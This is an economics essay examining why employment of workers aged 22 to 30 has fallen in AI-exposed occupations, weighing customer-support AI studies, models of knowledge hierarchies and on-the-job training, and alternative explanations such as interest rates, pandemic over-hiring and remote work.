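If AI is learning what experienced workers know, it can also pass some of that knowledge on to beginners. In customer support, for example, an AI assistant raised the output of new workers far more than that of experienced ones. Yet the October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Canaries dashboard shows noticeable declines in employment among customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, and growth in every older age group. One would expect the opposite from a tool that helps beginners most.

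### What the customer-support study found

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) is a study of 5,172 support agents who worked for a large American software company, directly or through contractors. (Erik Brynjolfsson is also an author of the payroll study.) The agents used chat to answer technical questions from owners of small American businesses. About 89% worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines.

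The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. It ran on GPT-3, an early language model, which the assistant's developers had trained further on past support chats, giving extra weight to the best agents' chats. It suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. Only two people trained agents to use it, so agents got access at different times, and the researchers could compare those who had the assistant with those who did not. Managers chose who went first, so this was not a randomised experiment, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

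Agents resolved an average of about two problems per hour without the AI assistant and 15% more with it. The gain depended heavily on skill and experience.

| Agents | Change in problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) |
| Most skilled fifth | No clear change |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 |
| More than a year in the job | No clear change |

Agents with two months' experience who used the AI assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Service quality fell slightly among the most skilled and most experienced agents.

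Part of the gain seems to have come from agents learning. When the software failed, agents who had used it for several months still handled chats faster than before they got it, at least if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. The assistant's suggestions also reflected habits that good agents practise without necessarily being able to explain, such as knowing when to ask a clarifying question, which complicates the idea that AI supplies only book knowledge.

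The study is harder to compare with the payroll data than it first appears, because it measured experience in months on the job. Its most experienced group included anyone with more than a year in the job, so it would class a 24-year-old with two years in the job as experienced, while the payroll study would class the same person as an early-career worker.

The AI assistant also made support agents' English more fluent, especially outside the United States, which might encourage American companies to move support work abroad. The assistant could therefore help beginners abroad while reducing hiring in the United States. Neither study tests this, and moving work abroad should also have reduced employment among older American representatives, but their employment has grown.

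### Whether later experiments agree

A newer experiment partly confirms the ranking. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, over four weeks in early 2024. They gave just under half, chosen at random, an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents used the suggestions in about 22% of chats.

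On average, agents with access identified the problem 8% faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. The table shows the effect of access for agents grouped by their earlier customer ratings.

| Earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Customer rating, in points |
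|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | −5.9% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −11.0% | No clear change | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −11.5% | −2.3% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.4% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −4.0% | No clear change | −0.28 |

Ni and colleagues found that the best customer service agents on Taobao did worse with an AI assistant. Agents there handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Slightly more of their customers also came back for more help. The researchers suggest that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked.

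The changes in ratings look too large, however. The lowest fifth used the assistant in about 39% of their chats, so a rise of 0.81 points implies that using it raised a rating by about two points out of five. Agents with unusually bad ratings in one month also tend to do better in the next, with or without AI, and the analysis may not have removed all of this effect. The results for speed are less likely to have this problem because the researchers did not sort agents by speed. The lowest-rated agents saved the most total chat time, but those in the middle saved the most time on diagnosis.

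The experiment also provides little evidence about experience, since every agent had been in the role for less than a year and most for four or five months. It confirms that weaker performers gain more, but not that beginners do. Ni and colleagues cite another recent field study of online chats, by Zhang and Narayandas, as evidence that less experienced or less skilled workers benefit most. Earlier experiments with writing, programming, law exams and consulting also found that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong performers.

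None of these results reverses the original ranking. But both customer-service experiments tested assistants that suggested text to workers who still did the job themselves. The experiments show how much AI helps beginners who have jobs, while the payroll data show whether firms employ beginners at all.

### Why higher output need not create jobs

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond wrote that firms might respond to more productive novices by hiring more of them, or by developing AI systems that replace the workers altogether. Their data did not include the company's demand for labour or the skills of the people it went on to hire.

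Part of the answer depends on how much more customers buy when a service gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose AI raises each worker's output by 30%, about the gain among less skilled and less experienced agents in the customer-support study. Suppose also that the price falls in step, to 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77% of its old level. Customers then buy 1.3 to the power *e* times as much as before. Each worker also produces 1.3 times as much, so the number of workers needed changes by this factor:

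1.3^e ÷ 1.3 = 1.3^(e − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Output sold (100 before) | Workers needed (100 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 88 |
| 1 | 130 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 148 | 114 |

The same improvement can therefore cut employment by 12% or raise it by 14%. If a firm keeps the savings as profit instead of lowering its price, customers have no reason to buy more, and the number of workers falls to 77 regardless of the elasticity of demand.

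Demand for customer support is probably not very elastic. People contact a support line because something has gone wrong, and they rarely pay per chat, so making support cheaper does not lead them to use it much more. Demand for software may be more elastic, since companies want many programs that they cannot justify at today's cost. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) acknowledges that the exposure scores ignore this difference. Two occupations with the same score could grow or shrink depending on how their customers respond to lower prices.

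The calculation also treats all workers as identical. It gives the number of people a firm needs but not whether they are juniors or seniors, which depends on how easily one can replace the other. In a standard economic model, if AI raises only juniors' output by 30% and pay stays the same, the number of juniors per senior changes by a similar factor:

1.3^(s − 1)

Here *s* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a firm switches between juniors and seniors when their relative cost changes. If *s* is 2, the firm employs 30% more juniors per senior. If *s* is 0.5 because the two do different jobs and depend on each other, the firm employs 12% fewer juniors per senior.

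The agents in the customer-support study took whatever question came next, so their employer could easily have used a newcomer in place of a veteran. AI that mainly helps newcomers should therefore shift hiring towards them. Weak demand could explain why companies need fewer representatives in total, and less hiring would reduce the youngest group first, but neither explains why the number of older representatives has grown.

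### How AI could extend the reach of experts

The rival view is that AI mainly benefits experienced workers, because it lets them do more with less junior help. The Stanford payroll study calls this possibility "increasing the leverage of experienced staff". The idea draws on a theory that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000.

Garicano described firms as knowledge hierarchies. Training everyone to handle every problem would be wasteful, so firms employ many workers who can solve the common problems and a few experts who take the ones those workers can't solve. In a law firm, for example, associates do the standard work and ask a partner about unusual cases. The number of workers each expert can support depends on how often those workers need help and how long helping them takes.

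Suppose a support centre receives 1,000 problems a day. A junior can handle 20 a day and solves 80% of them. An expert can handle 40 a day of the problems that juniors don't solve. The centre needs 50 juniors, plus 5 experts for the remaining 200 problems. AI can change these numbers in very different ways.

| Invented support centre | Juniors | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50 | 5 |
| AI helps juniors solve half the problems they used to pass up | 50 | 2.5 |
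| AI solves 600 routine problems alone | 20 | 5 |
| AI solves 600, and juniors check its answers | 27.5 | 5 |
| AI solves 600, and experts check its answers | 20 | 8.75 |

The example assumes that checking an answer takes a quarter as long as solving the problem. When AI assists juniors, they keep their jobs and the centre needs fewer experts. When AI works alone, juniors lose most of their work, because it takes the problems they could have solved. If only an expert can tell a good answer from a plausible mistake, the centre also needs more experts than before.

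Total staff in the last case falls from 55 to about 29, but in the payroll data, employment in exposed occupations has grown slightly. Higher demand could make up the difference. If cheaper service doubled the number of problems, the centre would need 40 juniors and 17.5 experts, which is slightly more people than before AI but 20% fewer juniors.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, developed a formal model along these lines. They assume that AI makes mistakes which look correct to anyone who does not know the subject, so people can check its work only within their own area of knowledge. The best response for a firm depends on how it uses AI:

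- If AI carries out the workers' tasks, the firm should hire fewer juniors but choose ones who know more. They have to check the output, and every problem they pass up takes an expert's time.
- If AI helps workers with their tasks, the firm can hire juniors who know less.
- If AI answers juniors' questions in place of an expert, or helps experts answer faster, the firm can also hire juniors who know less.

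In all these cases, the number of workers per expert first falls as AI improves and later rises. Demand for experts can therefore hold steady or grow for some years even if it eventually declines. Xu and colleagues conclude that the fall in junior employment reflects firms' decisions to automate and is not an inevitable result of the technology. This reading of the payroll data is reasonable, but those data helped to motivate the model, so the model's fit to them is not an independent test. In a related model by Ide and Talamàs, the outcome also depends on whether AI works independently or only gives advice.

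The distinction could explain the customer-support puzzle. The assistants in the experiments gave workers advice, which should favour beginners. Companies have since used AI to answer many customers directly, and customer service now has one of the highest automation scores in the Claude data. During Alibaba's experiment, a chatbot on Taobao already dealt with every customer first, and human agents handled only the cases it had not resolved. An assistant may make a beginner much better at the job, but the beginner may still not be hired because a chatbot now answers the questions that beginners used to answer.

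### Engineers who stopped delegating

Workers can describe whether seniors are using AI to do work they once gave to juniors, which payroll records cannot show. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), Yu and Moon interviewed 14 people in South Korea that March, for about 50 minutes each. Six were software engineers with at least six years of experience, two each from large companies, mid-sized companies and start-ups. The other eight were students or recent graduates preparing to enter the field.

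Yu and Moon's main finding, which they call "absorption", is that AI lets senior engineers do tasks they would previously have delegated, such as routine coding, documentation and first attempts at debugging. One start-up founder, who had dismissed many junior engineers in the second half of 2025, reported "no impact whatsoever" on the company's work and could think of nothing a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won.

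Another senior engineer said that AI had made code very easy to produce but that checking it took a lot of work. This is close to the last case in the support-centre example, where expertise is increasingly valuable for judging what AI produces. But the same engineer also thought that juniors could easily use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge of a field, which is the argument for AI helping beginners. The two views are compatible, since AI may help juniors learn a subject faster while leaving them unable to tell when its code is wrong.

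One senior engineer at a large company disagreed with the general account. This engineer could now do most of what juniors used to do, but said that the juniors' work and what they learned from it had hardly changed, except that they now had AI too. Yu and Moon suggest that large companies with formal training programmes protect junior work, while start-ups assign tasks more strictly by efficiency. Six interviews are too few to establish this, but the engineer's account shows that seniors can gain the ability to do junior work without their employer taking it away from juniors. A mid-sized company in the study deliberately gives newcomers small changes to carry through from first edit to release.

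These interviews can show how a change happens and how the people who made the decisions explain them, but not how common the change is or what would have happened without AI. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and the participants all had similar degrees. The eight junior participants had not started their careers, so they could speak mainly about university, and the evidence on how firms divide work comes from only six people. The founder's claim that nothing was lost is a personal judgement made within months of the dismissals, too soon for some losses to appear.

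South Korea also differs from the United States. Its workers have taken up AI unusually fast, and its large technology companies have mostly stopped recruiting juniors in annual groups. The founder dismissed juniors, whereas American firms have mainly hired fewer of them. The interviews support the idea that seniors with AI can replace junior labour, but they do not show that this is the main reason for the American decline.

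### Which view fits the employment pattern

The payroll pattern fits AI helping experienced workers better than it fits AI helping beginners. If AI mainly turned novices into competent staff within weeks, employers would have good reason to hire more of them and pay less for experience. Instead, employers have hired fewer young people and kept or added older workers.

The experiments do not contradict this, because they measured what people produced in jobs they already had. But they count against the idea that experienced workers themselves become more productive. In both customer-service experiments, the best agents gained little and did slightly worse on some measures of quality. In the American company's study, customers were also less likely to ask for a supervisor when the agent had the assistant, which suggests that AI reduced the demand for senior help. Customer support therefore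 gives little direct evidence that AI helps experts do more, even though employment there shows the age pattern this idea predicts.

Youth employment has declined in software and customer support, the two best-known examples, but perhaps for different reasons. In software, senior engineers can hand AI the tasks they once gave to juniors, as interviewees describe. Customer support agents mostly do the same work, so experienced ones have less to delegate. The spread of chatbots is a more likely explanation in customer support, and it would favour experienced agents even if AI didn't make them faster.

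Pay data are inconclusive. If AI had made experienced workers much more valuable, employers might have raised salaries to compete for them, but there is little sign of this in base pay. A better test would follow the same firms before and after they adopt AI, recording what juniors and seniors produce and whom the firms hire next. Studies of adopting firms track hiring by seniority but generally don't measure individual workers' output.

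The experiments are also becoming dated. One tested a tool from 2020 and the other a tool from early 2024, and in both a person was in charge of every reply. An AI agent that can work alone for several hours needs someone to set the task and judge the result, which may suit experienced workers better. It could also let a capable beginner take on work that once required years of practice. The customer-service experiments cannot show which effect is larger, because no one in them supervised an agent working alone for hours.

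## Simple work as the way juniors pay for their training

Judging an AI agent's work takes skill that people mostly learn on the job, and training them costs their employer money. Juniors have traditionally covered that cost by doing simple work. If AI does that work cheaply, a firm loses much of its reason to train juniors, even if it will need experienced people later.

The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that firms are reluctant to pay for training in general skills, which are useful to any employer, because a rival can hire the worker once the training is over. In *The AI Becker problem*, a July 2025 essay in Silicon Continent, Luis Garicano describes how professional firms get around this problem by giving newcomers work that earns money from the start. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which pays for the associate's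 training. Garicano argues that AI makes Becker's problem worse by removing this income.

### What happens when the simple work loses its value

Suppose a trainee does simple work worth 50,000 a year. The firm pays the trainee 40,000 and supervision takes 10,000 worth of senior staff's time, so the firm breaks even and loses nothing if the trainee later leaves. Now suppose AI can do the same work for 5,000. The trainee's work is then worth only 5,000 to the firm, because the firm could use AI instead for that amount.

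| Invented example, per year | Value of trainee's work | Wage | Supervision | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| AI does the work for 5,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | −45,000 |
| Same, with half the wage | 5,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | −25,000 |
| Same, with no wage | 5,000 | 0 | 10,000 | −5,000 |
| Trainee does harder work with AI's help | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

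Lowering pay would not be enough to make this arrangement work, because even an unpaid trainee would have to pay the firm 5,000 a year to be taught.

A training contract could help if it kept the trainee at the firm afterwards. Suppose the firm loses 90,000 over two years of training, and a trained worker is then worth 100,000 a year to any employer. The firm could recover its money by paying the worker 70,000 a year for the next three years. But a rival can offer 100,000 as soon as the training ends, so the contract works only if the worker cannot easily break it.

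Governments could also share the cost. Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme refunds up to 90% of wages during certified training, according to Silicon Continent. In the example, the maximum refund would be 36,000 a year, which would still leave the firm 9,000 short.

Faster learning reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. If AI cut the training from two years to one, the firm would lose 45,000 instead of 90,000. To break even, it would need trainees who can do more valuable work while they learn. Rost and Stephany describe this possibility as the "seniorisation" of entry-level jobs, in which juniors take on judgement and problem-solving once AI handles the simple tasks.

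### The race between AI and the trainee

Garicano and Luis Rayo, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, studied this exchange before language models became common. In an early version of their model, *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013), a novice has no savings and can offer an expert only work in exchange for training. The novice may leave at any time with whatever they have learned, and stays only because there is more to learn, so the expert has a reason to teach slowly.

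The published version, *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017), derives how slowly the expert transfers knowledge. The expert first trains the novice for free, just enough for the novice to produce 1/*e* (about 37%) of what a fully trained person produces. The novice earns the remaining knowledge through work.

A simplified calculation shows where the number comes from. Let a fully trained worker produce 1 unit a year, and let both people discount the future at a rate *r*. A novice who can already produce *x* could leave and earn *x* a year from now on. Staying means working unpaid for another *s* years and then earning 1 unit a year. The novice stays only if

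x ≤ e^(−rs)

The expert gains most by teaching right up to this limit. The novice's output grows during training, but later output is worth less today, and the two effects cancel out. If training lasts *T* years, each year is therefore worth e^(−rT) to the expert, and the total is

T × e^(−rT)

This is largest when *T* is 1/*r*, so the novice starts at e^(−1), or 37%. At a discount rate of 10% a year, training lasts ten years.

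*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI that can do everything below a certain level of knowledge, so a novice is useful only above that level. The effect on training depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, training is at least as profitable as before, because the expert would have started the novice above AI's level even without AI. If it is below *e*, the expert has less knowledge left to exchange for the novice's work, and the training gets shorter.

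The simplified calculation gives these results at a discount rate of 10%, if AI does not change what experts produce:

| AI's output alone, as a share of an expert's | Ratio | Years of training | Expert's gain, in units of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The gain falls slowly at first and then quickly as AI approaches the expert's level. Firms also pay for recruitment and supervision, which the table leaves out, so they would stop training well before the gain reached zero.

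AI can also make experts more productive. If AI alone matches half of an expert's old output but doubles what the expert can do, the ratio returns to 4 and the expert's gain is twice what it was before AI. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo calls this a race between a rising floor and a rising ceiling. To find out which is rising faster, a company would have to measure what its best-trained people produce with AI and what AI produces alone, and the Stanford payroll data include neither measurement.

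### Who learns from whom

Firms may also automate more than is good for the economy in the long run. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models this across generations. In the model, everyone works first as a novice and then as an expert. Each expert runs a project with a fixed number of routine tasks, gives some of them to machines and hires novices for the rest. Novices pick up the tacit knowledge of the expert they work for and become equally skilled.

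The economy grows because the best experts each train more than one successor, while the least skilled experts find nobody to work for them. If each expert hires *n* novices, long-run output grows from one period to the next by the factor

n^θ

where θ is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common.

Novices compete for the best experts by accepting lower pay, but they have no savings, so their pay cannot fall below zero. This prevents the most sought-after experts from charging the full value of what they teach. When a machine can take over a novice's task, these experts gain the extra output but bear only part of the loss from the missed training. They may therefore automate even when the future loss is larger than the immediate gain.

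In the basic model, when the best experts hire fewer novices, those they no longer hire find work with less skilled experts. Nobody is unemployed, but growth slows because fewer people learn from the best.

Ide illustrates this with an example in which automation reduces the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2, machines are twice as productive as novices, and θ is 0.5. Output immediately rises by about 68%. But growth per period falls from about 30% to 10%, so after three periods output is lower than it would have been without the new machines.

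The October 2025 version of the paper also estimated the possible losses to the US economy. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower long-run annual growth in output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% by about 0.35 points. At 30%, the slower growth would cancel an assumed one-time productivity gain of 7% within 20 years, and output would be about 14% lower by 2100 than without AI.

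The main text of the June 2026 revision includes no such estimate, so the earlier figures are best treated as illustrations. They rest on the assumptions that firms used AI only for automation, that about two-thirds of growth came from passing on tacit knowledge, and that AI did not speed up innovation.

The revision also shows that the result could reverse if automation saves experts enough time to run more projects, because they may then train more novices in total. Automating tasks that teach nothing does not harm learning. Ide thinks the loss of junior jobs has so far outweighed any such expansion, but acknowledges that the evidence does not show where the affected juniors went. Where they went matters because the model predicts harm when young people work under weaker mentors, even if just as many of them have jobs.

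There is evidence from outside AI that mentors matter. Ide cites Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais's study of engineers at a large American company. Younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

### How well this explains the present gap

The training explanation correctly predicts that firms hire fewer juniors and keep their experienced staff. But it also implies that firms should be dismissing recent recruits, because a trainee who started last month should be almost as unprofitable as one the firm has yet to hire. Separation rates show no sign of this. Employers may dislike dismissing people, or expect their current trainees to become useful soon, but those are additional assumptions.

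Starting pay is harder to explain, because it should have fallen too, but it has not clearly fallen in the payroll data. Firms may have stopped hiring because a pay cut would not be enough, as in the example. But this applies only where AI has taken over nearly all of a trainee's work. If it had taken over half, the trainee's work would still be worth 27,500, and the firm would break even at a wage of 17,500. Some employers should therefore be hiring beginners for less in occupations that AI has only partly automated.

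Trainees can also work longer hours in return for their training. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019) show in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* that under the best contract for the expert, an apprentice works harder than is efficient, for little or no pay. If a junior banker's working week grows from 60 hours to 80 and the salary stays the same, hourly pay falls by a quarter, but records of base salary don't show it. Longer hours could therefore hide some of the pressure on pay, but this is only a possibility until someone compares juniors' hours in jobs that are more and less exposed to AI.

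The explanation also fits some occupations much better than others. Lawyers and consultants need years of training and can easily take their skills to a competitor. Customer service agents become competent within months, so their employers have much less training expense to recover, yet employment of young people has fallen in customer service too.

The training account makes most of the same predictions as the routine-task explanation. It also predicts that firms will cut back most where training is long and workers can easily take their skills elsewhere, and least where firms can expect workers to stay. The Korean engineer's account that juniors' work at a large company had hardly changed fits this prediction, but one interview is weak evidence. The prediction cannot be tested with the Stanford data. Garicano wrote in the 2025 essay that the fall in graduate hiring, a correlation over time,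 was only the weakest kind of evidence for the argument.

### Whether a shortage of experts will follow

The argument is more persuasive as a warning about the future. If firms train fewer people now, there will be fewer experienced workers later, whatever the reason for the cut.

Catrinescu has tried to estimate when a shortage of senior staff would begin. In the main version of the model, firms have enough senior staff until 2032. The shortage then reduces output by 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The later figures are especially speculative.

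Experienced workers may also lose skills they no longer practise. Catrinescu cites a study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the centres began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed, but it suggests that a shortage of expertise could develop even if the number of experts stayed the same.

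One reply is that firms will start training again when experts become scarce. At least one large employer is planning ahead. According to the business school IMD, IBM plans to triple its graduate hiring in 2026 and has warned that cutting junior recruitment risks a shortage of experienced managers within a few years.

Scarcity alone does not solve Becker's problem, though. If a trained worker's value rises from 100,000 to 150,000, rivals can offer 150,000 too, and the firm that paid for the training may gain nothing. Scarcity does make it easier for a firm to recover its training costs, because trainees who expect to earn more later have a reason to accept low pay for longer. Training would probably pick up somewhat, but only after a delay, because a firm that notices the shortage in 2032 still needs years to produce an expert.

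Another reply is that AI can teach juniors. Customer-support agents kept some of their gains when their AI assistant failed, which is evidence that they had learned from it. If AI cut the cost of supervision in the example from 10,000 to 2,000, a firm could take on an unpaid trainee and come out 3,000 ahead, though few people can afford to work unpaid.

AI can also make learning less likely. Ide found in the 2025 version that AI assistants would help experts who had learned too little as novices, but could give novices less reason to learn through practice. Managers have often taught by correcting a junior's draft, and IMD points out that this is harder when AI wrote the draft. Managers now have to explain their decisions and bring juniors into discussions earlier, which takes more of the senior employees' time that firms are trying to save.

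Rayo favours a larger role for universities, which could teach students enough general principles to be worth more than AI alone when they start work. This would move much of the cost of training from firms to students and taxpayers. It would also be hard to plan, because students starting a four-year degree need to know what AI will be unable to do when they finish.

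## Explanations that do not depend on AI

Firms could also have stopped hiring beginners for reasons unrelated to AI. In the occupations most exposed to AI, more workers have degrees and can work from home, and employers hired differently during the pandemic. A Brookings review of the research adds that occupations differ in how much tariffs affect them and how much they rely on immigrant workers. Each of these differences is a possible confounder, meaning it could produce the same pattern without AI.

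Any explanation that does not depend on AI has to account for why employment fell behind among young workers but not among older workers in the same occupations. Most shocks to an occupation affect workers of every age. The exceptions are shocks that make beginners in particular less attractive to employers, and shocks that reduce hiring, because the youngest workers depend on it most.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test for several confounders by comparing occupations that are alike in one respect, such as the share of workers with a degree. The table shows employment growth in the quintile of occupations most exposed to AI minus growth in the least exposed, in percentage points, at firms present since 2018. Standard errors are in brackets.

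| Adjusted for | 22–25 | 26–30 | 35–40 | 41–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) | −4.8 (3.3) | +0.1 (3.1) | +3.1 (3.2) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −6.2 (3.4) | −1.1 (3.1) | +2.5 (3.0) |
| Remote work offered in job postings | −15.2 (4.6) | −6.6 (3.8) | +1.5 (3.9) | +2.1 (4.0) |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 (4.0) | −7.5 (3.4) | +1.5 (3.3) | +1.5 (3.3) |
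| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −4.5 (5.1) | +1.3 (4.8) | 0.0 (4.0) |
| Interest rates, remote work in postings and degrees | −8.0 (5.7) | −4.4 (5.2) | +1.4 (5.0) | +0.8 (4.3) |

Only the adjustment for degrees makes a large difference. But an adjustment can remove a confounder only if it uses a good measure of that confounder, and some of these measures are poor.

### Interest rates

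The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand. Iscenko and Curto Millet, the Google economists, blame the rate increases for the fall in job postings that began that spring.

Like any general slowdown in hiring, higher interest rates could explain the gap only if employment in occupations exposed to AI were unusually sensitive to them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this using estimates by Zens and co-authors of how employment in each occupation responds to a rate increase over two years. Exposed occupations were less sensitive on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap among young workers also appeared in occupations with both above-average and below-average sensitivity, and adjusting for sensitivity reduced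 it only from 17.9 points to 17.8.

This test is limited because Zens and co-authors estimated sensitivity from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods. The 2022 increases may have hit office work harder, for instance at young companies that depended on cheap finance. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledged two more limits in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. The estimates cover broader occupations than the exposure scores do, and they do not distinguish workers by age. The test makes it unlikely that the usual effect of interest rates caused the gap, but it cannot rule out an unusual effect in 2022.

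*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found a closer connection with interest rates. It used unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the monthly risk of claiming benefits in 22 broad groups of occupations. This risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in others, but the advantage shrank as the Federal Reserve raised rates. ChatGPT's launch appears to have greatly increased the risk in exposed occupations when the model leaves out interest rates, but this apparent effect is no longer significant when the model includes them.

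Their result shows how easily a researcher could mistake the effect of interest rates for an effect of AI. It does not show that interest rates caused the gap among young workers, because the records do not separate claimants by age and leave out most graduates who have never had a job. Rates also rose sharply only once in this period, just as generative AI began to spread, so the effects of the two are hard to tell apart.

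Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But an age group can keep shrinking for years after a single cut in hiring, which weakens this argument. In the invented example used earlier, 40% of the young group leaves each year. At that pace, if a lasting cut in hiring in November 2022 had produced a 15% shortfall by July 2025, the shortfall would reach about 17% by June 2026 without any further cut. The actual shortfall rose from 15% to 19%, so this delayed effect alone could explain about half of the recent widening. The other half is harder to blame on interest rates, which were falling by then and should have helped hiring recover.

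### The pandemic boom and its aftermath

Employment in exposed and less-exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT. Economists call this a pre-trend, and it is a sign that the two groups may not be comparable. The table shows the employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, using the approximate figures in the Stanford study. The monthly pace is a simple average, counting mid-2020 as June.

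| Period | Change, in points | Level at the end, compared with 2018–2019 | Average change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 to mid-2020 | +13 | +13 | – |
| Mid-2020 to November 2022 | −13 | 0 | −0.45 |
| November 2022 to June 2026 | −17 | −17 | −0.40 |

The initial rise was probably due in part to lockdowns, which closed restaurants and shops while office staff worked from home. The relative position of exposed occupations has since fallen by 30 points, but 13 of those only reversed the pandemic gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasise the other 17, because a simple correction for the boom should have stopped in late 2022.

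This is a good reply to the idea that employment was returning to normal. But the decline was about as fast before ChatGPT's release as after it. The declines before and after the release may have had different causes. For example, restaurants and shops were rehiring during the earlier decline, which would have raised employment in the less-exposed group.

A more elaborate version of the over-hiring explanation is that firms hired too many juniors in 2021 and have needed few new ones since. Those recruits would now be in their late twenties, so exposed occupations should have unusually many workers aged 26 to 30. But employment in that age group has grown slightly more slowly in exposed occupations than in others. Many of the extra recruits may have left, but the payroll data give this version little support.

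Frank and colleagues also found in unemployment records that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations started to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and levelled off after it. They consider GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code and became publicly available in June 2022, an unlikely cause because the risk also rose in legal and office work, where people had no use for it.

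They argue that if AI were the main cause, the risk should have kept rising as more people used AI. That would follow if firms were dismissing people, but the Stanford payroll data show that the young workforce shrank because firms hired less. People who have never been hired usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so claims can stay stable while employment among the young falls.

Frank and colleagues' evidence on graduates is more relevant to beginners. Using about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, they compared the first jobs of the classes of 2021 and 2022 with those of earlier classes at the same stage. The recent graduates took a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI, even before ChatGPT's launch. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, and this pattern was if anything clearer. Neither gap changed sharply at the launch. This looks like a general shortage of good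 first jobs that began before AI could plausibly have caused it.

Frank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's launch is a poor dividing line for measuring the effect of AI. They are right, partly because models improved continuously and employers may change their hiring based on what they expect AI to do later. Neither of these reasons counts against AI as an explanation. The LinkedIn data cover job starts only through December 2024, so they provide little evidence about whether AI has added to the problem since.

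### Technology companies

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic, and postings for software developers fell sharply after peaking in early 2022. That same year, a change to Section 174 of the American tax code began requiring firms to deduct research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. Frank and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that this discouraged firms from employing developers.

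Neither event explains the age pattern by itself. The tax change, for example, made experienced developers more expensive too. But both could have reduced hiring, which would have reduced the number of young developers. If so, the gap should shrink a lot when technology jobs are left out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the technology slump explanation by excluding technology jobs from their sample of firms present since 2021, where the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles is 19.3 points. The gap is 19.0 points without computer occupations, and 16.6 points without firms in the information sector and computer systems design. Each test leaves some technology jobs in the sample, such as developers at banks in the second, but these can hardly account for most of the remaining gap. The technology slump is a good explanation for part of the fall in young developers' employment,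 but not for the gap across all exposed occupations.

### Why remote work could hurt beginners

Remote work could affect young and older staff in opposite ways, because beginners learn from colleagues and experienced people spend time teaching them. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied this among software engineers at a large American online retailer. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together, while others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart or had members in other cities. When the offices closed in 2020, only the teams that had sat together lost that proximity, so the researchers could compare how their work changed with how the other teams' work changed.

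Engineers at this company review and comment on each other's code. While the offices were open, those who sat with their whole team received 23.9% more comments than those on teams split between the two buildings. After the offices closed, most of that advantage disappeared, a relative loss of 18.3%. Young and newly hired engineers lost the most, and the researchers found no detectable effect among engineers who were neither young nor new.

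Experienced engineers, meanwhile, got more of their own work done. Those who no longer sat near their teammates wrote about 0.6 more programs a month, compared with experienced engineers whose teams were already apart. Remote work made juniors harder to train and seniors more productive in the short run, which could give firms a reason to prefer seniors.

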